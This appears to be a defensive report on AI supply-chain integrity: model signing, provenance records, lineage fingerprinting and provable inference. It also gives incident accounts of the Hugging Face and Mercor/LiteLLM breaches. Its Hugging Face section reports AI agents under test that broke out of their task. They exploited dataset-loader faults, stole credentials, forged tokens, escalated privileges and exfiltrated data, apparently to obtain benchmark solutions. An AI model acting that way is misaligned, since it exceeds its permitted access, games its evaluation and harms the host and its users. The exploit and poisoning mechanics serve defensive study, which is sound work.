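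Publishers of open models have less control. They can publish a warning and sign a corrected version, but anyone who copied the bad one can keep running it. Microsoft and NVIDIA write in their joint advice, "The original developer cannot control every copy or subsequent modification."

The risk of false confidence justifies changing how companies present signatures, but not giving up signing. Instead of using words like "verified", Tarnbrook's registry could state who signed the model and when, and list the backdoor tests separately, including any that nobody has run. An engineer would then see that a valid signature doesn't mean the model passed those tests.

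Withdrawing models by signing date can remove unaffected ones, because a model signed after the attack may have trained on an older, clean copy of the data. To withdraw only the affected models, Tarnbrook needs a record of each model's training data.

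## Records of how a model was made

Tarnbrook's data engineer can sign the claims dataset and its training job can sign the finished model, but those two signatures don't show that the model was trained on that dataset. To find which models were trained on a poisoned dataset, Tarnbrook needs a provenance attestation, which links the hashes of a training run's inputs to the hash of the finished model.

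### SLSA and in-toto

Software developers already use in-toto, a framework for signed records of the steps in making a piece of software. Each record contains the hashes of the files a step used and the files it produced. If an output hash from one step matches an input hash in the next, the records form a chain that anyone can follow back to the start. The owner of the pipeline can also specify the order of the steps and who may perform each one, then check the records against that plan.

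SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) mainly covers building a program from its source code. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), an SLSA provenance record lists the finished file, the service that built it, and the instructions, settings and components used. Google and Meiklejohn and colleagues both treat a training run as a build, in which case the components are the dataset, the base model and the libraries.

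SLSA sorts builds into levels with increasing guarantees. The lowest level with any requirements only requires a record of the build to exist. At the next level, a hosted service has to produce and sign the record, and at the top build level, user-supplied code must not be able to reach the signing key. Tarnbrook's training job would fall short of the top level if it signed its own record, because a malicious library would run with the job's permissions and could sign a false one. It would be safer for the service that runs the job to sign the record from outside the job as soon as training ends.

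Few model makers seem to do any of this. According to the abstract of an October 2026 talk at an OpenSSF event, models "remain outside" SLSA, in-toto and software inventories. The gaps it lists include lineage records scattered across different tools, and pipeline histories that someone could alter without a trace.

### Following a poisoned dataset

Suppose Tarnbrook trains its claims model, and the travel insurance team then trains it further on travel claims. The table shows the chain of records, with each hash shortened to four characters.

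| Record | Signer | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims dataset | Data engineer | Export from the case system, 2 March | 7a1c |
| Training code | Code storage service | Changes that a second engineer approved | 5e90 |
| Checkpoint | Training service | Dataset 7a1c, code 5e90, Wexcombe's base model 2b6f | c3d8 |
| Fine-tuned travel model | Training service | Checkpoint c3d8, code 5e90, travel claims 91be | f402 |
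| Deployment | Deployment system | Model f402 | Running for the travel team since 4 May |

In June an engineer discovers that an attacker altered the claims before the data engineer signed them, much as an attacker overwrote the training file of Mitiga's customer. An investigator searches the records for 7a1c and finds checkpoint c3d8, then searches for c3d8 and finds the travel model. The travel team's own data was clean, so without the chain of records nobody would have had much reason to suspect its model. The deployment record gives the date the model went into use, so the adjusters know which travel claims to review. The investigator can also leave in place a model that Tarnbrook trained in May on last year's claims. Withdrawing models by signing date would have removed that one too.

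The chain doesn't show who altered the data or whether a backdoor survived the travel team's training. It also doesn't show which claims were altered, because a single hash for the whole dataset reveals only that something differs. If Tarnbrook had also hashed each claim, the investigator could compare the hashes with those of an earlier copy and list the claims that changed.

The records will also be incomplete if a Tarnbrook engineer trains a quick variant outside the training service. That variant will have no chain, so the search for 7a1c will miss it. The serving machines should therefore refuse any model without a chain, just as they refuse any model without a signature.

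### The IETF draft

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, lets anyone submit a draft. In March 2026 Raza Sharif of the London company CyberSecAI submitted one that would extend the chain to every answer a model gives. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes five records, each containing a signature, a timestamp and the hash of the record before it:

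- The training data record covers the hash of every document. A Merkle tree, the structure that Sigstore's log uses, combines them into one value.
- The weights record contains the hash of the model.
- The quantization record is for models that someone has compressed by storing each weight less precisely. It contains the hashes of both versions and the size of the rounding error in each layer.
- The deployment record ties a running copy of the model to a signing key.
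- The output record is a signature, made with that key, over each answer and the hash of the request.

The proposal is an individual's draft, so its file name begins with "draft-sharif". The names of drafts that an IETF working group has adopted begin with "draft-ietf". "Standards Track" on the first page is only the status that Sharif intends for it. The version of 31 March was valid until 2 October 2026. According to its standard notice, readers should cite it only as work in progress. Tarnbrook shouldn't treat it as a standard, but the design is specific enough to test.

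The tree of document hashes is the most useful part. If a customer asks whether Tarnbrook trained on a certain letter, the company can use about 19 hashes to prove that it did, without showing anyone the other 399,999 claims. Proving that it did not is harder, because this kind of tree has no short proofs of absence.

When a volunteer compresses an open model's files, the developer's signature no longer matches them. The quantization record would partly solve this problem. Sharif suggests that an unusually large error in one layer may reveal tampering. However, the draft's list of threats includes a model that looks harmless at full precision and misbehaves once compressed. If ordinary rounding brings out the bad behaviour, the errors will probably look ordinary too.

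For a company like Tarnbrook, it matters more that the draft's weights record has no field for the training code or a base model. The draft mentions fine-tuning as a stage but gives it no record, so the link to Wexcombe in Tarnbrook's table would be missing. The output signatures would also be awkward in a dispute over an old claim, because providers are supposed to change the signing key at least monthly and remove the old one from the public list 30 days later. A customer who wants to check a two-year-old answer would have to ask the provider for the archived key.

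### The AI bill of materials

A chain of records gives the history of one model, while an AI bill of materials lists everything in a system. With this list, a company can quickly find out whether it uses a component that has turned out to be dangerous. In May 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of 50 elements, in seven groups, that an AI bill of materials should contain at minimum. The European Commission also took part.

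| Group | Elements | What it asks for, in part |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the inventory, when and with what tool, and the author's signature |
| System | 9 | Components, version, how data moves between components, what happens to users' data |
| Models | 13 | Producer, hash, licence, predecessor model, training methods, known weaknesses |
| Datasets | 10 | Hash, source, how someone collected and labelled the data, sensitivity, licence |
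| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to any hardware inventory |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

These elements add to those for ordinary software, which CISA and its partners updated in July 2026 in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. Tarnbrook's inventory would show that its claims dataset contains medical records and that an outside firm labelled it. If that firm had a breach, Tarnbrook could search its inventories for the firm's name.

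The list is voluntary, and the French cyber agency ANSSI expects it to change as the technology does, according to its page *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding how much a system may decide on its own, but left it out because countries may cover that in their safety rules. The group also acknowledges that an inventory protects no one unless it feeds into tools such as vulnerability scanners.

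The list is weaker on the links between models, datasets and training code. It includes a hash of each model and each dataset but has no element for the training code, and a link to documentation is enough to describe the training. The records for a system with two models and three datasets could meet the list without showing which dataset went into which model. Tarnbrook would know that it had dataset 7a1c somewhere but would still need the chain to trace it to the travel model.

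The law firm Foley gives an example of why buyers need such records. A manufacturer's inspection tool starts missing defects after the vendor updates the model. The cause could be corrupted training data, a tampered model, a vulnerable library or an outside service that the vendor never mentioned. Foley advises buyers to require an inventory by contract, and an update whenever the vendor retrains. It also warns that a vendor's own account may not be enough for a lawsuit or a forensic investigation.

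One tool, kBs-aibom, marks each entry in an inventory as declared, inferred or unresolved. Most entries about training will be declared, because outsiders have no good way to check them.

### Why outsiders can't rebuild the model

Someone who doubts the record of how an ordinary program was made can sometimes rebuild the program from the same source code and compare the hashes. This seldom works with a model, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can change between training runs. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it gets 1,000, because it rounds away each 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

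The chips that train models do thousands of additions at once and don't always combine them in the same order, which can slightly change the result. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so these small differences grow. Two runs with the same code and data will usually produce different weights, and a hash can't show that the two models are nearly the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a finished model's answers can also vary, even when it runs on a user's own hardware and always picks the most likely next token.

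Engineers can make training repeatable by forcing a fixed order of operations, which may slow it by only a few per cent. But an outsider would also need the same chips and software, enough money to repeat the training, and the data. Tarnbrook can't give 400,000 claims with medical reports to everyone who doubts its records, so repeatable training would help the company check its own pipeline much more than it would help outsiders.

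Outsiders must trust whoever signed the records. In the IETF draft, the training data record includes a field for whether all the documents are licensed and another for how many were flagged in a screening for poisoned data. A company that had trained on stolen data could enter "true" in the first field and zero in the second, sign the record, and produce a chain in which every link passes verification.

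### A neutral signer

Having somebody other than the developer run the training reduces the need to trust the developer. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues built a platform that does this (*AIBoMGen*, 2026). The developer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings. The platform trains the model, hashes all inputs and outputs, then signs an in-toto record and a bill of materials with its own key. The developer can't run any code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record.

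This restriction also makes the platform impractical for now. The prototype handles only classification and regression (predicting a category or a number) with one training framework, so Tarnbrook couldn't train its language model there. The platform would also need access to the medical reports. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service, which would give outsiders a signer with less reason to lie. The signer could still confirm only which dataset the developer uploaded, not whether the developer had stolen it.

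### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor hashes the software it loads there and signs a report with a key tied to the chip. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can then check which software ran. (The same feature can withhold a dataset's key until approved software is running.)

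*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a framework for recording how a model was trained, unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name. The framework hashes each input, runs the training step in a protected area, and signs a record of the inputs, the software and the result. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, which links them in a chain, and a version of Sigstore's log stores them all. When the framework was tested by fine-tuning two small language models, training took less than 8% longer.

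The overhead seems acceptable, but the tests were preliminary and the models were very small by current standards. The prototype protected the main processor and its traffic with the graphics chip, which does most of the computation in training a large model. Protection for the graphics chip itself was only emerging when Spoczynski and colleagues wrote. By March 2026, Sharif could use a protected mode of NVIDIA's H100 chip as the example in the draft's hardware field.

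Their framework also excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing. That is reasonable when Tarnbrook rents machines and worries about a rogue employee at the cloud company, but much less so when the suspect is a developer who trains on its own machines, because the developer can open the case. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite cost, dependence on one supplier and a history of side-channel flaws as reasons for doing without Intel's protected areas.

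Even a perfect chip could only confirm that certain code processed a certain dataset, whether or not the data was poisoned. This would still be useful because it would stop a developer from later replacing the dataset in the record with a cleaner one.

A cryptographic proof of the training itself would remove the need to trust the chip. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes one that shows which batches of data and which updates produced a model. Such proofs are still too slow for the largest training runs.

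### Family resemblance in the weights

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free tool, ignores the records and looks for signs of shared ancestry in the models. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, it first compares the two models' configurations and counts them as related if the specifications match exactly. Otherwise it loads the weights and combines five signals into a score between 0 and 1:

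- **Embedding anchor similarity** compares how the models arrange tokens relative to one another. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token, and the arrangement is particular to a training run.
- **Embedding norm distribution** compares the sizes of those lists, which reflect how often words appeared in training.
- **Norm layer fingerprint** compares the small layers that keep numbers within range, because fine-tuning barely changes them.
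- **Layer energy profile** compares how the size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last.
- **Weight-value cosine** compares the weights directly. Between models from separate training runs, the correlation is close to zero.

The kit leaves the tokenizer out of the score because many unrelated models share one.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated ones, counting a score of at least 0.70 as a match. The kit classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly (96.4%). It missed three related pairs and falsely matched one unrelated pair, for a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed copy, and it separated Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of Meta's design. Its mistakes involved drastic changes, such as using a 12-layer model to train one with four layers, each half as wide.

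A 96% score is less reassuring when the kit searches for a model's ancestors than when it compares two models. Cisco supplies fingerprints of about 150 base models. If one in 56 comparisons between unrelated models gave a false match, searching the whole collection would return two or three false relatives for every model. The real rate is probably lower, because Cisco deliberately filled its test with difficult pairs, but a match should still be investigated further.

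The kit could catch a vendor that signs a record stating it trained a model from scratch when it had adapted someone else's. If Wexcombe withdrew its base model, Tarnbrook could also use the kit to search its own registry for unrecorded descendants. The kit can't identify the training data, though, because two models that Tarnbrook fine-tuned from the same Wexcombe base, one on clean claims and one on poisoned claims, would both match that base.

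### Proving which model answered

If Tarnbrook sent its claims to a model on another company's servers, it would have no model files to hash or compare. The company could advertise one model and answer with a cheaper one. The output signatures in the IETF draft wouldn't prevent this, because the company holds the key and can sign any output.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that gives customers a mathematical proof of which model answered them, so they don't have to take the provider's word for it. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. It then attaches to each answer a zkSNARK, a short proof that is quick to check and reveals nothing about the weights. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer, and the check fails if a different model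 produced the answer.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on a compressed version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main figures. The system handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics chip. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and lasts for about 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so a customer doesn't need special equipment.

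Producing the proofs is the most computationally demanding step. It takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At FlashProve's speed, this would take about nine seconds. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a workshop on verifying AI development, describes real-time proofs for leading models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

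A customer might not need a proof of every answer. Tarnbrook could wait until it had received 10,000 answers and then demand proofs for 100 picked at random. The proofs would then take less chip time than the answers did. If the provider had used a cheaper model for a tenth of the answers, the chance of all 100 proofs passing would be about 1 in 38,000.

This works only if the provider runs its model in the exact way that FlashProve can prove. FlashProve proves a version that uses whole-number arithmetic and picks each token by a fixed rule, while commercial services generally use ordinary rounding arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 answers from ordinary software with the whole-number model's choices, and none matched at every token. An honest provider that ran its model normally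 would therefore fail the strict check. FlashProve also has a looser check that allows some deviation, but passing it doesn't establish how the provider produced the text.

FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, which wouldn't hold a long medical report. It works only with models that use part of their network for each token. A proof covers only the tokens that someone chose to check, which in Anthropic's main test was one token per answer. The customer needs to get the commitment from someone trustworthy because, as Ticong notes, a customer who takes it from the provider has no independent way to identify the model.

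The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove the protocol's security properties and to build a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier, which customers would run, has no such guarantee, although it agreed with the reference on every test. Anthropic describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research prototype and hasn't announced plans to use it for its Claude models.

FlashProve ties an answer to a set of weights, regardless of how the developer made them. To trace a bad answer back to the dataset, Tarnbrook would need the provider to put the commitment in a signed chain like the travel model's. Tarnbrook would also have to trust whoever signed the dataset's record.

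## The July 2026 break-in through Hugging Face's dataset servers

Before Tarnbrook can sign a dataset or train on it, one of its programs has to open the file, and a malicious dataset can attack the machine that opens it. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. Anyone can upload a dataset to the site, and servers called workers open it so that visitors and programs can view its rows. An intruder uploaded datasets that made the workers reveal the company's passwords and then run commands.

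The fullest account is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a timeline published on 27 July, 11 days after the company first disclosed the break-in. The intruder was a group of models that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking ability.

### Two faults in one loader

A dataset can come with a configuration that specifies where the data is and how to read it. A program called a loader follows this configuration. Both faults were in the same loader, according to the timeline's summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces.

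#### Reading the server's own files

HDF5 is a file format for storing large sets of numbers. An HDF5 file can contain the numbers themselves or a reference to another file that holds them. The intruder uploaded valid HDF5 files whose references pointed to files on Hugging Face's server. The worker followed the references and returned the files' contents as if they were rows of the dataset. This gave the intruder the worker's source code and environment variables, which included passwords and tokens.

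The loader had a list of permitted web addresses, but according to the IT firm noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the list covered only remote addresses, not files on the same machine.

None of the intruder's code ran at this stage, so scanners that look for hidden programs, such as those that check pickle files, would have found nothing. Hugging Face's first disclosure described both faults as ways to run code, but the timeline corrected this.

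Heber (2026), director of the HDF Group, which maintains HDF5, writes that the feature worked as documented and that Hugging Face fixed the problem in its own software. In a later post, *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*, the group objected to a conference talk that had called it a flaw in HDF5. Because Hugging Face's repair did not change HDF5, Tarnbrook and other users of the format can't protect themselves by installing an update. They have to decide for themselves whether the files they receive may refer to other files. The HDF Group wants to add a mode for untrusted files that would refuse such references by default.

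The HDF Group's defence may not cover a separate HDF5 technique, mentioned in OpenAI's technical report on the incident, that made a worker return a small piece of its memory. Unintentionally returning memory is normally a programming error rather than a feature, and the report does not specify whose error it was.

#### Running code from a template

The second fault involved Jinja2, the template language also used for chat templates. The loader accepted a template inside a dataset's configuration and evaluated it without a sandbox. A template can contain expressions, and without a sandbox those expressions can reach Python's own functions, including those that run system commands. Before any agent ran a command this way, one of them confirmed that it would work.

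Hugging Face's transformers library already ran chat templates in a sandbox, so the danger was well known. The company had not applied the same protection to datasets, perhaps because people don't think of a dataset as something a program runs. The intruder had already obtained source code, which probably made the template fault easier to find.

#### The same mistake elsewhere

Similar flaws can affect companies that process datasets on their own machines. *CVE-2026-66007* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of software flaws, describes one in Datasets, a widely used Hugging Face library for loading datasets. Some datasets consist of a folder of files and a list of their names. The library did not check those names properly, so a malicious list could point to a file outside the folder. OSV rates the severity as medium. The flaw affects versions up to 5.0.0, and the developers have fixed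 it. If Tarnbrook loaded a dataset containing a malicious list with an affected version, a private file from its machine could end up among the training examples.

### From one worker to the internal clusters

The intruder first ran a command on a worker on Saturday 11 July, and eventually ran code on 41 workers, by OpenAI's count. The table shows how it moved further into the company over the next two days. The times for 11 July and the last step come from Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), an IT vendor's summary.

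| Time (UTC) | What the intruder reached | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 19:53 | Full control of machines that run the workers, 11 in all | The cluster agreed to start containers with access to the machine's own files |
| 11 July, 19:59 | An internal database | A permanent password in the worker's environment |
| 11 July, 20:23 | 136 production keys | One stored secret held all of them |
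| 11 July, 21:23 | The company's private network | A stolen VPN key |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Administrator rights beyond the original cluster | Several clusters shared one connector, whose account had too many rights |
| 12 July, 23:08 | Source code | A GitHub integration with permission to write |

The events in the first and fifth rows were three hours apart. OpenAI says the whole progression, from running code on one worker to administrator and machine-level access across several clusters, took less than 13 hours.

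The intruder also used the metadata service, which gives programs on a rented cloud machine temporary credentials on request. The workers could reach this service, and with its credentials the intruder could pose as the machine and request more tokens.

The stolen secrets included a key that Hugging Face used to sign login tokens. With it, the intruder could make valid tokens instead of stealing them. According to OpenAI, one agent used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

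noze concludes that the chain depended on identities more than on code. That seems right about everything after the first worker. The shared connector had administrator rights because of a setup error, and fixing that error would have cost far less than finding every fault in a loader. The sources differ on how far the connector's rights extended. noze describes administrator access across several clusters, while OpenAI reports it for one connected cluster, with the ability to start a privileged container in another.

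*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys. The intruder still read the secret containing the 136 keys.

### What the intruder did and took

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters of related steps. The first was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, after the company had cut off network access. Nearly 5,000 of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the intruder got into the company's systems. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677. Hugging Face later corrected its account to say that the intruder was active in its systems for about two and a half days.

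The company believes the intruder wanted the solutions to ExploitGym, the security benchmark on which OpenAI was testing its models. Investigators found that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, another security benchmark. Hugging Face first described these files as answers, but softened the wording on 30 July. According to the timeline, the only customer records the intruder read were technical data about searches on the dataset server.

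OpenAI's report adds to this list:

- The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.
- They copied a private CyberGym archive of 16 megabytes, encrypted it and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset.
- They read a small number of rows from private datasets, including ten from a dataset for evaluating models.
- They collected credentials for the company's VPN, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging platform.

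It is unclear whether all of the private rows came from the five datasets that Hugging Face counted. If some did not, its figure is slightly too low.

The intruder used public datasets on Hugging Face to move stolen material and to send commands to the workers, so other people could read some of it. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat intelligence team reports listing 544 objects in two of these datasets and retrieving 510, including stolen files that were largely intact. These all dated from a period of less than nine hours. Hugging Face can't find out who else copied the files before they disappeared, although it can replace exposed passwords.

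Five datasets is a small number for a site of this size, probably more because the intruder's goal was narrow than because of the defences. With the same credentials, an intruder who wanted customers' private datasets in general could have kept going. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had copied its internal database in bulk, but as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out, such findings apply only to the machines and logs that investigators examined.

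### What "no evidence of tampering" rested on

Hugging Face said in its 16 July disclosure that it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and hosted apps. It made a stronger claim about its own container images and software packages, which it said were "verified clean".

The second claim rested on a comparison of hashes, which according to noze showed that the published images and packages matched the hashes Hugging Face expected. This is good evidence if the company kept the expected hashes somewhere the intruder couldn't write. The intruder could write to source code, so it's fair to ask where the hashes were kept.

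noze also reports that a review found no unauthorised commits or branches. OpenAI's report, on the other hand, describes agents changing a private source repository on 13 July, opening a draft pull request (a proposal to merge a change) and triggering an automated workflow that contacted an outside address. The change never reached the main code, a release or a running system. The two accounts are compatible only if the review meant changes that survived or shipped, which is how *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts it.

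For the public models, Hugging Face had to rely largely on its logs. It used GLM-5.2, an open model running on its own machines, to help reconstruct the intruder's actions from them, because commercial models had refused to process real attack commands. The intruder had encoded much of its traffic. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that investigators found the rest after reproducing the intruder's key. Even then, according to the timeline, they deciphered most but not all of the encoded material.

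The intruder also had real users' credentials, including 14 that an agent had found in a public Hugging Face dataset on 10 July, similar to those in Truffle Security's scan. If someone changes a model with its owner's token, the log entry looks like an ordinary change by the owner, so Hugging Face might struggle to recognise the tampering.

#### Whether signatures would have helped

Publisher signatures would have let outsiders check part of the claim themselves. Suppose Wexcombe had signed its base model in June with a key it kept off Hugging Face. After the break-in, Tarnbrook could have run the usual signature check on the model without knowing anything about Hugging Face's logs.

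Few publishers on the hub sign their models, so outsiders could check most models only against a copy or a list of hashes they had saved before 11 July. Tarnbrook would have such a copy if it kept its base models in its own registry, as Unit 42 recommends.

A signature that the hub makes on a user's behalf, as in Kaggle's prototype, would have been weaker protection here. Hugging Face's systems accepted the intruder's forged tokens. If a signing service had accepted them too, the intruder could have replaced a model and signed it in the publisher's name.

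Signatures would have revealed nothing about the five datasets, because the intruder copied them without changing them.

### The repairs

The company's disclosure lists most of the repairs. Heber describes the change to how HDF5 files are handled, and noze describes the change to the metadata service.

| Repair | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| The loader handles references to outside files in HDF5 datasets differently | Workers returned their own files as dataset rows |
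| Hugging Face closed the route from a dataset's configuration to running code | The loader evaluated templates without a sandbox |
| Containers can no longer reach the metadata service | A worker could obtain its machine's cloud credentials |
| Clusters apply stricter rules about what they will start | Probably the containers that gave the intruder control of whole machines |
| Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution | The intruder held working passwords, keys and tokens |
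| Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines | The intruder had left programs running on them |
| A serious alert reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day | Security tools raised alerts over the weekend, but nobody connected them in time |

The first two repairs would have kept this intruder out. The others matter more in the long run because they limit what an intruder can do with a faulty loader, and a service that accepts files from anyone will probably have another one at some point.

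The disclosure also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This was sensible, but it left part of the clean-up to people who could not know whether the intruder had used their token.

### Isolating the machine that opens the data

Heber advises any service that opens untrusted HDF5 files to give the reading program as few file permissions as possible, and to reject references to outside files unless the service needs them. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, recommends short-lived credentials with few permissions in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, and sums up its main advice as "isolate what executes code". That rule is slightly too narrow for this case, because a company following it might isolate its training jobs but not a server that only reads files. The intruder got passwords from Hugging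 Face's workers before running any code on them.

Tarnbrook has the same problem on a smaller scale. Customers upload claim letters through its website, and the labelling firm sends back datasets that it has edited. Tarnbrook could open these files in two stages:

1. For each delivery, a new container starts with a copy of that delivery and nothing else. It has no passwords, no network connection and no access to other files or the metadata service.
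2. The program in the container opens the delivery and writes the rows out as plain text.
3. A second program, outside the container, holds the storage password. It checks that the rows have the expected columns and types, then saves them.
4. Tarnbrook deletes the container.

With this arrangement, a dataset that exploited the file-reading fault would return only the contents of an almost empty container. One that exploited the template fault could run commands, but the container would hold no credentials to steal and have no access to other machines. To go further, the intruder would have to escape the container, which is much harder than reading a password from an environment variable.

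Hugging Face's worker held a permanent database password while it opened strangers' files, presumably because the same program also had to record the results. Separating the two jobs makes a service slower, because each container takes time to start, and more complicated, because someone has to maintain the checks in the third step. For Tarnbrook, which receives a few large deliveries from the labelling firm each year, a delay of some seconds hardly matters. It would matter more for a site that opens new datasets all day, but a break-in would also do such a site more harm.

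The second program must treat everything it receives as text. If it evaluated a template or followed a file path found in a row, it would reintroduce the same faults on a machine that does hold a password. Isolation also does not detect poisoned rows.

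## Training data stolen from Mercor and Fireworks AI

Tarnbrook can isolate the machines where it opens datasets, but the labelling firm keeps its own copy of the claims on machines outside Tarnbrook's control. In 2026 attackers stole data from two companies in a position similar to the labelling firm's. Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for large AI developers. Fireworks AI trains and runs open models for other companies, so it handles its customers' data and sometimes holds keys to their storage.

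### From a security scanner to Mercor

The Mercor breach started with Trivy, a free program that many software projects use to search their code for known flaws. According to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*, TeamPCP, the group that later offered Mistral's code for sale, exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's release system in late February and took an access token. The Trivy team disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March TeamPCP used its remaining access to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of the component that runs Trivy in automated jobs. Projects that requested an older version by its tag therefore got TeamPCP's code, while those that had pinned a commit hash did not.

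LiteLLM, a free Python library that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface, was among the projects running Trivy. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically, which let the poisoned scanner read the tokens for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. The scanner needed access to the code but not to those tokens, so LiteLLM could have run it on a machine without them.

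TeamPCP used the tokens to publish two malicious releases of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. They contained a program that collected passwords, cloud keys and access tokens and sent them to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's own. In 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even if nothing on the machine used LiteLLM. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* says that a mistake in this version exposed the attack. The program kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a machine at the research company FutureSearch.

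#### When it happened and for how long

The releases date from 24 March, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) and a lawsuit against Mercor incorrectly give 27 March, but LiteLLM was already adding advice for affected users to its update on 25 March.

Sources disagree on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, and most press reports repeat that. An alert from NHS Digital, the technology body of England's health service, says PyPI blocked them at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. Integrity360 puts FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48. Forty minutes from the first upload would have ended at 11:19, before anyone had noticed the attack, so the longer figure is probably right. LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and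 Jaff, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the packages were gone by 16:00. A company checking its records should search the whole period from 10:39 to 16:00, as LiteLLM also advises.

### What Mercor confirmed and what the attackers claimed

Mercor confirmed to Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. It said that it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were working on it. It did not answer questions about Lapsus$, an extortion gang that claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes from the company. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make some theft plausible but are not enough to establish the total. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, although security researchers think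 it was working with TeamPCP.

The Next Web gives a breakdown of the claim:

| Claimed material | Size |
|---|---|
| Video interviews and identity documents | About 3 terabytes |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes |
| User database | 211 gigabytes |

The article says Mercor found that about four terabytes had been exposed, but it attributes the breakdown of that data to court filings and the hackers. Mercor's statement to Nolan contains no figure, so four terabytes is best treated as the attackers' number. The class action filed on 1 April alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud.

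The size of the claimed theft is also a poor measure of the harm to Mercor's customers. Most of the claimed data is video of people, which matters a great deal to those people. The AI developers, however, worried about losing their labelling rules and data selection criteria, which might fit in a few documents. Nobody has confirmed that the attackers took those rules or criteria.

Meta paused its work with Mercor, which could protect only the data Meta had not yet sent. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated. Anthropic had made no public comment by early April.

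#### The 153-gigabyte archive

The malicious releases collected credentials from far more companies than Mercor. The security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen credentials, which Help Net Security says contains 433,909 files. Hudson Rock traced 118,829 of these files, all copied from automated build machines, to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Many of the other files contain passwords or cloud keys with nothing to identify the owner, so some victims may not know that their credentials were stolen.

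A second security company, CloudSEK, also counted close to 2,500 organisations. It used a separate dataset of about 434,000 stolen files, but the totals are so close that both companies probably analysed the same stolen data. CloudSEK stressed that it was counting exposure, not confirmed breaches. A stolen password does no harm if its owner replaces it before anyone uses it.

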